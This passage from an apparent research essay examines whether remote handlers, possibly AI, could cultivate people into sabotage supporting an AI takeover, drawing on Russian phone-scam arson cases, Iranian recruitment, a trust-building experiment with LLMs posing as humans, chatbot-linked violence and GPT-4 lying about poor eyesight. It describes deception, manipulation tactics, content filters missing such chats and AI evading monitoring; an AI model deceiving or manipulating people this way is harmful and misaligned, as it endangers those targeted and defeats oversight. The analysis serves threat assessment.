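That looks like the foot-in-the-door effect outside the laboratory, but the rising pay, or the handlers' choice of whom to keep, could explain it just as well. ICCT doesn't report what share of the 172 perpetrators in its data moved on to more serious tasks in this way, or how many dropped out as the tasks got worse.

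Some handlers skip the small steps. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), journalists posed as a 26-year-old Estonian and answered a recruiter who advertised on a pro-Russian channel. After a brief exchange, the recruiter offered money for spying, arson and murder. He was brisk and sometimes rude, and he made no effort to befriend them. The journalists could not link the account to any particular attack, but officials from four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled real cases.

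Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security research centre, told the reporters that this kind of recruitment was "trash fishing", with a very low success rate and almost no cost. The recruiter could accept a low success rate because he didn't need any particular target. He even asked the supposed Estonian to suggest targets.

*Russia's low-level agents*, a Leiden University study of 145 people, found that Russia reused its agents quite frequently, so the popular picture of an agent hired once and dropped is only partly right. The agents were mostly men in their mid-thirties. ICCT reports that roughly 90% of the perpetrators in its dataset acted with at least one other person. The two datasets cover much the same campaign and very likely many of the same people, so their agreement isn't fully independent. But both suggest that much of this sabotage came from groups and continuing arrangements,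 where recruits had companions who could encourage them.

About a quarter of the perpetrators ICCT studied (44 of 172) had a criminal record. Richard Moore, then head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in 2024 that Russia was relying on criminals out of desperation and that they were unreliable and fairly easy to catch. The other three quarters, for whom the researchers found no record, are more worrying if the question is whether ordinary people can become saboteurs. Many of them, however, were short of money, in debt or living as refugees.

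Another 26 people held clear pro-Kremlin views. ICCT notes that they were often paid several thousand euros, arguably because they would take on more sophisticated attacks, and that the group behind the London fire had itself approached Russian intelligence. These recruits resemble Rodney Wilkinson at Koeberg more than someone a handler courted, because they supported a cause before they had a handler.

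ICCT doesn't say how many of the 172 were insiders. It sorts perpetrators into young people, settled members of diasporas, criminals and extremists, believers, and travellers, and none of these groups is defined by the access a person's job gave them. About half had travelled to the country to carry out the attack and left straight afterwards, so they are very unlikely to have worked at the place they attacked. Guarded sites could be targets too. In Latvia, a group recruited by Russian handlers prepared to burn a truck inside a critical infrastructure facility. But ICCT doesn't describe any member of the group as an employee there, and its update contains no case of somebody wrecking their own workplace.

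Not all of this recruitment was remote. Friends were crucial in recruiting the youngest. Ukrainians from territory Russia now occupies commonly heard from someone they had known before the war. Handlers also found recruits in prison, and one planner of attacks in Germany had stayed in touch with his former militia commander. The Serbians who left the pigs' heads had reportedly trained for their missions at home under a twelfth man. ICCT gives no total for any of these routes, so nobody can tell from its figures how many saboteurs were recruited solely through messages from strangers.

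Some of the Israeli cases also began with someone the recruit knew. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* reports that a student among the five people indicted on 6 December 2026 got his first offer through an acquaintance in Ukraine, who presented it as surveillance of people suspected of theft or infidelity. The student then brought in a soldier, who brought in two more people.

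An AI handler can't make personal introductions of this kind itself, because it has no old comrades or cousins. But it might need only one recruit who does, since that person can vouch for the work to friends who would have ignored a stranger. Because the friends trust each other, the handler has to win over far fewer people from a distance.

### Fear, price and impatience

The reason for a refusal matters because a handler can do more about some reasons than others. If recruits refuse over money, how far they will go may depend on little more than the handler's budget. Some evidence supports this. The Tel Nof technician wanted to be paid before he tried to harm his commander. In the December 2026 case, when one recruit told the others that a request for photographs of an airport was plainly Iranian espionage, another allegedly replied that they should ask for more. Moti Maman, who twice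 entered Iran to discuss assassinations and later received a ten-year sentence, said "We are only human" and told interrogators that he didn't know what he would have done for a million dollars, according to Crissy (2026), in *Iran's Israeli spy network*.

But the size of the payment explains less than these remarks suggest. Stern's handler offered him $3,000 for each burned vehicle, but there is no report that he burned one. The reservist from Holon was offered 100,000 shekels to kill his commander. Most of the travellers in ICCT's data carried out their operations for a few hundred euros. People differ widely in how much money it takes to get them to act, if they will act at all. It is usually cheaper to find someone who will act for little than to raise the offer to someone reluctant, but only a handler who can look elsewhere has that choice.

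The evidence for fear is at least as strong. The technician's refusal to use a weapon is attributed to fear, and Stern was nervous about a parcel. A handler can do little to ease a realistic fear. Someone who burns a car in a strange city and flies home has a fair chance of getting away with it, whereas an insider who damages equipment at work would quickly become one of a few suspects. If fear was the main obstacle, it should deter insiders more than almost anyone else in these datasets.

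Conscience must have stopped some people, but it is hard to find in the record because someone who breaks off contact for that reason usually leaves no trace unless they report it. In the December case, a woman in Eilat refused to film a location for the soldier when she recognised it as a military base. She might have acted out of loyalty, caution or both.

This evidence comes mainly from arrests, which skew it in more than one direction. It mostly leaves out people who walked away early, so the recruits we can see are more willing than the people handlers approached. It also leaves out successful saboteurs who were never caught. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but they rarely identify the perpetrators, and some probably had nothing to do with Russia. Damage inside a plant might also pass for an accident.

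Arrests can also make it look as if a recruit refused to carry out a plot when the police stopped it first. The Washington Institute describes a cell that spied on military sites for about two years. The authorities discovered it after its members moved on to watching a senior military figure whom they had been told to kill. More serious tasks attract more attention, so the absence of completed assassinations in Israel is partly due to its security services, not just to the recruits' scruples.

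Affection played little part in the cases that have become public. Sefi Berger, an Israeli police captain who investigates Iranian recruitment, says in Fox News' *Israeli police say Iran using WhatsApp, Facebook, blackmail to recruit spies* that a recruit is sometimes "looking for a father figure or a friend". The remark deserves some weight because Berger has seen far more of these exchanges than the public has, but the published details are nearly all about tasks and payments. The court concluded that Stern had acted for money, even though his handler used a woman's name.

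Handlers' impatience may explain some of the failures. The Washington Institute found murder plots under way as little as nine days after recruitment. The technician's handler told him to choose between arson and serious spying in the same month they first made contact, promised him $500 but sent $47, and then decided he was a policeman. A handler who behaves like this gives a recruit hardly any reason to take a risk for him. Iran's methods also looked crude compared with how Israel prepared its recruits in Iran.

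An AI with money to spend could easily avoid these mistakes. It could pay on time, remember every earlier conversation and wait a year before asking for anything difficult. But a longer relationship would also give colleagues and investigators more time to notice it. No case made public so far comes close to testing whether the technician would have agreed to stop an aircraft for a patient handler who had always paid him.

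## People deceived into arson by telephone

Many of Iran's and Russia's paid recruits knew, or could have guessed, that they were working for a hostile state. In Russia, however, callers have persuaded people to commit arson by convincing them that they were helping the authorities. Posing as bank staff, police or security officers, the callers first took people's savings and then talked some of them into setting fires, usually as part of a supposed operation to catch the thieves. They gained people's trust over days or weeks, through authority rather than affection. These cases still count as remote cultivation, because the callers built that trust entirely at a distance in order to use it later. They are the best evidence that remote cultivation can lead people with no earlier wish to damage anything to commit sabotage.

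### How many attacks

The independent Russian news outlet Mediazona made the most thorough count. Its *The police are already looking for you. I’m a scammer* (2025) records 187 such attacks between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and January 2025. Over the same period, arson as a protest against the war almost disappeared.

| Year | Attacks organised by callers | Attacks in protest at the war |
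|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 71 |
| 2023 | 89 | 21 |
| 2024 | At least 92 | 1 |

The attacks came in bursts, which suggests somebody was coordinating the callers. At least 37 took place in the six days from 29 July 2023, and 65 of the 92 in 2024 fell between 13 and 27 December. Russia's Interior Ministry said in August 2023 that practically all the callers were in Ukraine and following the same orders, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers tricking citizens* (2023). But Mediazona says nobody knows whose initiative it was for the call centres to start inciting attacks, and that the Ukrainian authorities publicly distance themselves from the practice.

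Mediazona also counted at least 47 attacks on polling stations during the March 2024 presidential election, in which people poured dye into ballot boxes or set fire to voting booths. The total of 187 apparently does not include these attacks, since only 27 of the 92 it lists for 2024 fell outside the December wave.

Some of the attacks were minor, such as setting off fireworks in a shopping centre. Not everyone involved was deceived. A law enforcement source told the state news agency TASS that fraudsters had offered people money for the December attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Wave of attempted arson attacks hits Russia* (2024).

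Later official figures measure something different, so they can't extend Mediazona's series. The news site Fontanka (2026) reported in October that investigators had sent 39 cases against 57 teenagers to court since January, accusing them of setting fires for Ukrainian intelligence, apparently mostly for money. The newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that 56 people aged 12 to 24 had been detained since July 2025 on suspicion of arson or sabotage after recruiters reached them through a dating chatbot. A dating service is an obvious place to look for sabotage motivated by affection, but this figure counts suspects and doesn't separate those who acted out of affection from those who acted for money or out of fear.

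In September 2026, people posing as officials were still getting others to set fires. Smolentseva (2026) reported in Izvestia, in Russian, that a 17-year-old near Moscow had burned a police car and a payment terminal at a petrol station for strangers who claimed to belong to a security service.

### The case of Zhumagul Kurbanova

In the summer of 2023, people claiming to be security officials told Kurbanova, a 66-year-old pensioner in St Petersburg, that her savings were in danger. She took out loans worth 200,000 roubles (then about $2,000) and moved the money to an account they called safe, but it vanished.

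The same people then offered her a way to punish the thieves, who were supposedly inside a military enlistment office. They said a fire there would drive the thieves out. They told her that setting it was her duty as a citizen and promised a state reward of 50,000 roubles. They also said she would owe a million if she refused.

On 1 August she went to the office. She became nervous at the door, dropped what she was carrying and set fire to the spill. She recorded a report for the callers and went home, confident that the authorities would soon thank her. When two plainclothes officers knocked at two in the morning, she didn't realise they had come about a crime.

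A fire set by a St. Petersburg woman caused nearly 92,000 roubles (about $1,000) in damage, according to Meduza's *St. Petersburg resident given 10 years in prison for arson* (2024). Investigators treated her as having worked with the instigators for money, and a military court sentenced her to ten years for terrorism. "I honestly admit what I did, but I'm not a terrorist!" she told the court. She said she had wanted the fraudsters jailed so that nobody else would suffer.

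Kurbanova had good reason to present herself as deceived, and the callers had promised her money, but the reward was only a quarter of what she had lost. Meduza's *Arson by proxy*, which summarises the first 16 cases, notes that people in her position often acted in front of security cameras and sometimes made no attempt to escape. Someone who thought the police were on their side would be more likely to behave this way than a paid saboteur.

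Her sentence was harsher than most. Of the 56 verdicts Mediazona could trace, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 were prison terms. The prosecution's choice of charge seems to have mattered more than the damage. All five people convicted of terrorism were imprisoned, though they had done much the same as people who avoided prison. Ekaterina Babaeva received the longest term, 13 years, for setting fire to an enlistment office with her 17-year-old son while streaming it live to the callers.

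### Why people went through with it

Most of these people thought they were serving the state, so the callers didn't have to persuade them to betray it. Mediazona found no one convicted of arson in this group who clearly opposed the war, and character references in court often described them as patriots or supporters of the president. In the first known case, in August 2022, a 65-year-old Moscow woman burned a senior military official's car after callers told her it would help Russian soldiers. Her relatives said she supported the war.

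People who would never have attacked an enlistment office for Ukraine agreed to attack one because they were deceived into thinking they were working for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. These cases are therefore weak evidence that a remote handler can talk people out of their values. They strongly suggest that a handler may not need to, because a false account of the act can make those same values a reason to carry it out.

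Stealing from victims first made it easier to persuade them to commit arson. Someone who has just lost their savings and taken on debt badly needs a rescuer, and the callers had already presented themselves as rescuers. Dmitry Baranov, aged 21, reportedly sent fraudsters 3 million roubles (almost $30,000), which they promised to return if he attacked an enlistment office in Yekaterinburg, according to Meduza's *Police blame Ukrainian scammers for wave of arson attacks and explosions*. This was escalation of commitment in which the next step was a crime rather than another payment.

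The callers could exploit an imaginary loss as well as a real one. Tuaita Shamsudinova, a single mother in Tver, sent them nothing, but she came to believe that she owed money on loans that didn't exist and set a fire to clear them. She soon realised she had been deceived and reproached the caller, who told her that he was a scammer and that the police were already looking for her.

When the story failed, some callers turned to threats. Vladimir Vaitzel, from the Sverdlovsk region, did not believe the story about terrorists in the enlistment office and refused. The supposed FSB officer then said that Vaitzel's family would face trouble, and Vaitzel later stood trial for arson. A 62-year-old woman in Kazan told investigators that callers had threatened to kill her daughter, according to The Moscow Times' *Phone scammers coax Russians to set fire to military offices* (2023). Once a caller turns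 to threats, trust matters mainly because it makes the threats believable.

The callers also kept victims away from anyone who might have talked them out of the attack. They forbade victims to discuss the operation, sometimes under a supposed state secrecy agreement, and rang constantly. Galina Ivanova, aged 76, received hundreds of calls in the month before she set fire to a minivan near a recruitment office, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *St. Petersburg pensioner jailed for 10 years*. Just before an attack, the callers stayed in continuous contact, apparently for fear that the victim would reconsider, and often watched through the phone's camera. This removed much of the time victims would normally have had to reconsider on the way. It also made it harder for them to pretend to obey, as some of Milgram's participants did when he gave orders by telephone.

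Warnings from other people could come too late. Zhanna Romanovskaya, a clerk in Vladimir, told her boss that she was working with the FSB and would soon get her money back. He told her that fraudsters had deceived her, but she didn't believe him. Elena Degtereva's son stood in her way, but she pushed past him.

Most of this detail comes from defendants' testimony, which appears at length in 24 of the 45 published verdicts. Defendants gain sympathy by stressing deception, but the judges had no obvious interest in agreeing with them, and in 26 of the 45 verdicts they noted that unidentified people had deceived the defendant they were convicting.

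### From fires to bombs

Harry Stevens described an escalation in Small Wars Journal in May 2026. News reports confirm two of the bombings behind it, but they leave real doubt about what the bombers knew.

On 24 December 2025, an explosion in southern Moscow killed two police officers and the man who had brought the device. Stevens says the man was sitting in a parked car. According to DW, Russia's Investigative Committee said officers had seen a suspicious person near a police car and approached to detain him. METIS's *IED event in Moscow* (2025) reports that Russian law enforcement said online fraudsters working for Ukraine had coerced him. Sources in Ukrainian military intelligence instead called him a local man acting against the Kremlin's policies, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Moscow eliminates police officers who tortured Ukrainian prisoners*. Each account suits the side that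 gave it, because Moscow would prefer the man to have been deceived and Kyiv would prefer him to have been a dissident.

Two months later, an explosion beside a patrol vehicle at a Moscow railway station killed a 22-year-old man and a police officer. Officials first said the man had set off the device himself, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Police officer killed in apparent suicide bombing at Moscow station* (2026) reported. Later that day, according to Nasha Niva's *It became known who blew up police officers near the station* (2026), Vladimir Putin said that somebody else had set it off remotely, and that the man had probably been recruited online and might not have known everything.

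A third explosion came after Stevens's article was published. On 1 August 2026, a bomb carried by a woman killed three people and injured 21 outside a Moscow restaurant, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Know About the Deadly Moscow Restaurant Attack* (2026). A guard had turned her away from a private event. The dead were the woman, the guard and a customer. HuffPost Greece (2026) reported that she apparently hadn't known what she was carrying. It is uncertain how closely her recruitment resembled that of the arsonists.

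The evidence for other parts of the escalation depends more on Stevens. He reports that in August 2025 Russian security services stopped a plot in which callers had convinced or coerced five elderly women to bomb military facilities. He also thinks callers have probably been involved in attacks on telecommunications, which would be a more serious target than a recruitment office, but he gives no details.

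Bombings are an escalation from arson in the harm they cause, but they may demand less of the person carrying the bomb. Kurbanova knew she was lighting a fire and had to go through with it despite her nerves, whereas someone who thinks a parcel is harmless only has to deliver it. If the official accounts are right, the callers caused more deaths by telling the carriers less, so the bombings are poor evidence that a caller can talk someone into knowingly killing.

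### How often it fails

Most people the callers rob never set fire to anything. Mediazona says the conversation usually ends once the money is gone, leaving the victim in debt. It also says nobody fully understands how or why the callers choose which victims to ask to commit arson, so the share who agree is unknown.

A rough calculation shows how rare the attacks are. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a forecast by a senior executive at Sberbank, the state-controlled bank, that fraudsters would steal up to 360 billion roubles in 2025, over 20% more than the year before, which implies somewhat under 300 billion in 2024. If the average victim lost 500,000 roubles, roughly Ivanova's loss, there were up to 600,000 victims in 2024 and about one recorded attack for every 4,000 of them, including the attacks on polling stations. The average is a guess, and a lower one would make the attacks even rarer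 relative to the number of victims. Callers probably asked only a small fraction of the victims to burn anything, so the rate of agreement among those asked was probably higher than one in 4,000.

The attacks often did little damage. Most of the first 16 did none, because police or passers-by intervened or the fire didn't catch. In Yekaterinburg a man scorched a window, causing 2,700 roubles (about $30) of damage, and then went to the police himself, according to The New Times. The targets were mainly places open to the public or reachable from the street. Police often caught recruits on the spot, which didn't harm the callers but meant they could rarely use the same person twice.

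Some people refused. In November 2026 the state-supported news site Life.ru reported that a pensioner in Sochi had lost a large sum to fraudsters in June. Four months later, callers posing as the FSB offered to return it if she helped to expose a "traitor", who was in fact a soldier they wanted to kill. She talked to her relatives, realised what was happening and rang the emergency number. Officers found an explosive device in her flat, so she had gone a long way with the plan before she stopped. The FSB said that she had avoided prosecution by reporting it. This account comes from the agency itself, which benefits from the publicity.

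Petr Vetchinkin, an 18-year-old student in Moscow, died by suicide in late December 2024. His mother said that strangers had been calling and messaging him that day and that he had refused their instructions to carry out an attack. Someone who refuses may still be under severe pressure and need help as well as questioning.

### Whether it would work on an insider

An insider's knowledge of the equipment may be less protection than it seems, because most of the arsonists knew they were starting a fire and were deceived about whom it served. An engineer who understands exactly what happens when a pump stops could still believe that the security service needs it to stop.

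Insiders have other defences. They know who normally gives orders at the site and can usually check with them. They also know which colleagues an accident might kill, whereas many of the arsonists thought the people inside were criminals. A caller would have to explain why a real authority wanted the damage and why management mustn't know. One of Stevens's cases comes close to this. A man told to take a package into a building used by the security services in Crimea said he had thought it contained surveillance equipment for finding traitors among the staff. Stevens doesn't say whether the man worked there.

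The other cases involving official buildings also don't test whether callers can recruit insiders. Yuri Petrash, a 22-year-old student who said that fraudsters had promised to return his money, received ten years for burning the doors of an FSB building, which he could reach without special access, according to The New Times' *22-year-old student from St. Petersburg received ten years* (2025). In December 2025 the FSB detained a student who allegedly meant to carry a bomb into a town administration building and hand it to an official, as Caucasian Knot's *The FSB has detained a student in connection with a terrorist plot* (2025) reports. Mediazona describes no employee who damaged equipment at their own workplace and no insider who received such a call and saw through it, so we can't tell from the record whether callers have failed with insiders or never tried them.

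A more realistic danger may be an insider who does something small for someone else. In March 2026, by Stevens's account, callers coerced a 20-year-old footballer into robbing and killing a woman in her home. They separately convinced the woman's 16-year-old daughter that the footballer was a law enforcement officer, and she let him in with no idea why he was there. At a guarded site, the equivalent would be an employee who lets in a fake inspector. That request looks like ordinary work, as giving the overdose did to most of Hofling's nurses, and the employee's knowledge of the machinery is irrelevant.

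Besides having staff call back on a known number, an employer can pass on the FSB's reminder to Russians that it never gives citizens operational tasks by telephone. The employer can also offer help early to an employee who has lost money to fraud. The Sochi callers came back four months after the theft, knowing that the victim still wanted her money.

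## What AI partners have persuaded people to do

The callers who talked Russians into arson were apparently human, so their record indicates what an AI could do only if an AI can win trust and use it about as well as they did. One experiment suggests that it can, at least when the request is harmless. AI companions have also been linked to violent acts, but the people involved seem to have been losing touch with reality, and nobody has shown that the AI was pursuing a plan.

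### A week of messages

Gressel and colleagues ran their experiment alongside the interviews with people from scam compounds. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked each to exchange text messages with two partners for seven days. One partner was a university employee and the other was a program built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, but both were presented as human. The program was instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that the researchers had adapted from real scam playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic.

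At the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the AI more. If there were no difference between the partners, chance would produce a gap in overall trust at least that large only about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and on how connected people felt, and less certain on reliability (p = 0.076). Reliability may matter more for sabotage, because someone asked by a friend to break the law has to believe the friend's promises, such as that nobody will get hurt, as well as enjoy the friend's company.

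The volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive". Some wondered during the week whether it was human, but nearly all of those decided that it was. One asked directly and accepted the AI's answer that it was typing between work projects. When the researchers later revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers think this was mostly hindsight, but people had evidently noticed oddities during the week and explained them away.

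On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but that depends on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If one of the four turned the AI down, it would do so about 7% of the time.

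The comparison has other weaknesses. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, using different pretexts, so some people may have preferred the productivity app. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal work, so the AI beat amateurs rather than professional fraudsters. The volunteers came mostly from a university and its networks, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, though the researchers say nothing in the study caused this. Those who stayed received a small payment and had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could have kept the attention of a stranger who was free to ignore it.

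Gressel and colleagues argue that some of these limits led their study to understate the danger, since their volunteers were probably more used to digital technology than most fraud victims. That is reasonable for trust but less convincing for compliance, because people who join a university study have good reason to assume that nobody in it will harm them. Both AI models are also out of date. Newer ones can probably hold a better conversation, but developers may have made them harder to use for deception, so it's unclear what results a repeat would produce.

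Installing an app is among the smallest requests, arguably smaller than sending money. It is free, takes a minute and harms nobody, and the person can delete the app later. More than half of the volunteers still didn't install it when the AI asked. Some probably just couldn't be bothered, but a handler who wants sabotage has to overcome that too.

How much an AI's advantage would matter for sabotage depends on whether it persists as the requests become more serious. The experiment's result, 10 out of 22 people for the AI against 4 out of 22 for the human, gives an odds ratio of 3.75. At the guarded site where a human handler has a 1% chance with each of 30 people, the same odds ratio would give an AI about a 3.6% chance with each, and a 67% chance of recruiting at least one instead of 26%. If a two-person rule meant that it needed two of them, and each decided independently, the chance would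 rise from under 4% to about 30%. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the ratio would hold. Being a good listener may well make the difference when the request is trivial, but make almost none when the person would have to damage something and risk prison.

### Who makes the request

Fraud gangs already use AI for much of their communication with victims. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. Many victims have therefore already confided in someone whose messages were partly written by AI. But the insiders consistently described the final step of taking the money, which senior staff handle, as too important to automate.

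Their reasons also apply to sabotage. The stage is short, and one mistake can waste weeks of work. The person doing it has to improvise, notice when a victim is becoming uneasy and answer objections. A request for sabotage would presumably meet more objections than a request to invest, so a handler would need these skills even more.

The gangs' caution is weak evidence about what AI can do, though. Extraction also involves running the fake platform and laundering the money, which are separate jobs from persuasion. Insiders said the main obstacle to automating more of the work was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. In the experiment, the AI made its own request at the end and did better with it than the human partners did with theirs.

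Safeguards did little to prevent any of this. The researchers asked models from three companies, each playing the invented persona, whether they were AIs. They asked each model five different questions, 20 times each, and the models did not admit it in any of the 300 answers. The researchers also ran three content filters over 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged some, but always for irrelevant reasons. One, for example, classified an affectionate joke as harassment.

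The filters failed because a friendly message is harmless when read on its own. One of them, Meta's Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of conversations in which a fake tax official made threats. The romance-baiting conversations in the test covered only first contact and trust-building, so the results don't show whether a filter would flag a request to commit sabotage. That request might be the easiest part of a sabotage plot to detect if a company is filtering the conversation. An AI running on computers that no company monitors would avoid that filtering.

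### Jonathan Gavalas

Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. On 4 March 2026 his father sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California, alleging that Google's chatbot Gemini had sent his son on an armed mission near Miami International Airport and later encouraged him to kill himself. The account of the missions comes from this lawsuit, and the complaint doesn't include full transcripts or the context of the conversations, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*.

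Gavalas was going through a divorce, and he and his wife had stopped paying their mortgage, according to county records. His family's lawyer says he had no history of mental illness. By the family's account, he began using Gemini in August 2025 for things like shopping advice and video games, then switched to a voice version. Within weeks he regarded it as his wife and believed it was conscious and being held captive. Gemini allegedly called him its king, told him federal agents were watching him, and said his father was working for a foreign intelligence service.

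On 29 September, according to the complaint, Gavalas drove about 90 minutes to a storage site near the airport, wearing tactical gear and carrying knives. He was to intercept a truck bringing a humanoid robot that would serve as Gemini's body, and to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no evidence or witnesses. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes the family's lawyers: "Luckily, no truck arrived." When Gavalas reported this, Gemini allegedly told him to abort. On 1 October he went back and tried to get into the storage site to look for another supposed body, but that mission was called off too. He died the next day.

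If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas continued past several points where people might be expected to back out. He had an hour and a half in the car to reconsider, and he returned two days after the first mission failed. The headline of *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes him as resisting the call for a mass casualty event, but the report itself describes no refusal. No truck came, so nobody knows whether he would have attacked one with a driver inside.

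Google has called the conversation fantasy role-play. It says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, told Gavalas it was an AI, and referred him to a crisis line many times. It added that its models generally handle such conversations well but "are not perfect". The family says that when Gavalas asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no. They also allege that Google's systems flagged his account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Their lawyer told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether a human reviewer ever saw the most alarming conversations.

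Google's account and the family's could both be true, since a chatbot can give out a crisis line's number and later return to the story. The full transcripts could show who introduced the idea of a mission, which matters most for judging whether an AI can talk a person into violence. The family says Gemini took on a persona Gavalas hadn't asked for. If he suggested the rescue himself and the chatbot only played along, the case would be much weaker evidence of persuasion, though still a serious product failure.

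In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company argued that the claims concern what the chatbot wrote rather than how Google designed it, and that they raise difficult questions about free speech. Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims. Google also said in the motion, according to Peter Beck's report for Court Watch, that Gemini once tried to end the conversation for Gavalas's safety and that he answered that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled when Beck wrote, and no ruling appears to have been reported since.

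### Jaswant Singh Chail

A court has tested the facts of an earlier case. On the morning of 25 December 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in a private part of the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to "Sarai", an artificial partner he had designed on the app Replika. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

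The order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) only partly supports the common description of the case as one in which a chatbot encouraged an assassin.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chail forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
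| 5 December | He tells the chatbot that he is an assassin and asks if it still loves him |
| 11 December | The chatbot replies that his purpose is to live |
| 22 December | He asks about acting earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassures him |
| 24 December | He says he will die the next day; the chatbot says it would never allow that, but agrees that they will be united in death |
| 25 December | Police arrest him |

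Chail had his plan for most of a year, and his weapon for three weeks, before he first wrote to the chatbot, so it can't have given him the idea, but it may have strengthened his resolve. He told one psychiatrist that the hope of being united with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive. That psychiatrist thought Chail was psychotic and that loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist did not think he was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

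The chatbot may also have helped to stop him. Chail told police two months later that, while hiding in the grounds, he had remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live, and had decided to give himself up. This explanation suited him, and it doesn't fit easily with the account of the officer, who described seeing Chail walking through the grounds and approaching him. Hilliard nevertheless accepted that Chail had abandoned the plan because of what he remembered. If that is right, one sentence from a chatbot outweighed months of preparation. Handlers who hope to direct someone through affection face the same risk, since the person can remember something else the partner said and abandon the plan at a critical moment.

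Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by the day of his arrest, and possibly from September, but had first thought of killing the Queen while he was well. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five on licence.

### How much the cases say about sabotage

Chail and Gavalas each became attached to an AI before attempting violence, although in Gavalas's case the attempt is only according to his family. Gavalas allegedly got his target from the AI, while Chail chose his own. The answers Chail got from his chatbot changed with whatever he had just said, as one would expect from software built to be agreeable.

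No public evidence shows that either AI was working towards a goal. A handler who wanted destruction would probably have sent Gavalas to a real target, not to wait for a truck that didn't exist. His family argues that Google built a defective product, which put staying in character ahead of safety. The two cases are therefore poor tests of what a deliberate AI handler could achieve, and the failure of both attempts is only limited reassurance.

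Gavalas's alleged mission answers one objection to remote cultivation, that a loving friend has no believable reason to ask for damage. An AI partner can claim to be a prisoner who needs a body or needs to get out, which is a reason no human persona could use. To someone who believes this, breaking into a building looks like a rescue. The story also works best when the AI is open about being an AI, so it doesn't depend on the kind of deception that Gressel and colleagues tested. Some of the places it would make targets, such as a company's computer rooms, have employees who work around AI all day. Most of them would presumably dismiss the idea, but an employer might still want to tell staff in advance that a chatbot's plea to be freed is a warning sign.

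Few people are likely to believe such a story as completely as Gavalas allegedly did. Chail believed he was talking to an angel through the app. A handler can't easily produce that state of mind or control what a person in it does next. Someone who is losing touch with reality may also struggle to do a difficult job among colleagues without drawing attention.

Relying on colleagues to notice would be a mistake, though. Chail hid his purchases and told his family he was leaving to start training with the Royal Marines. Gavalas worked alongside his father in the family business. A check of medical records would have cleared them both, since Chail had no earlier diagnosis and Gavalas, if his lawyer is right, had no history of mental illness.

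Neither man had a job that gave him access to his target, though Chail had tried to get one. Early in 2021 he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, partly to get close to the royal family. The police rejected him and he abandoned the other application. He later got into the castle's private grounds without authorisation, so a determined outsider can sometimes get further into a guarded site than its owners expect. But he had to plan and practise for that himself, and he did not reach the Queen.

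Other violent acts by chatbot users are even weaker evidence of persuasion. O'Brien describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT intensified the paranoid delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother in 2025. He also reports that OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for furthering violent activities, considered telling the police, and later learned that she had opened a second account. In February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia. O'Brien does not report that the AI assigned either user a task. Courts and newspapers also see only the conversations that end terribly, and nobody has counted the people who closed the app after a chatbot suggested something equally wild.

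### Hiring instead of befriending

An AI could pay someone to do a task without first winning their affection. In an early safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4, with some help from a researcher, got a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

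That task was as harmless as installing an app, and the worker could do it from a keyboard. But Iran's and Russia's handlers hired their recruits in much the same way, and there is no obvious reason their offers would have failed if an AI had typed them. An AI that hired people would also face the same limits as those handlers, and someone working only for money has little reason to protect the client from the police.

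## Whether the acts a takeover needs are within reach

Whether people will commit sabotage for a remote handler matters to an AI takeover only if the takeover requires sabotage, and takeover scenarios involve very different kinds of human help. In Holden Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mainly need people to rent servers and buy property for them. Another plan might require someone to set fire to a warehouse or shut down a machine that only a few employees can reach. Capable robots could eventually do any of these jobs, but until then a plan's feasibility depends heavily on what each job requires of the person who does it.

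### Four kinds of act

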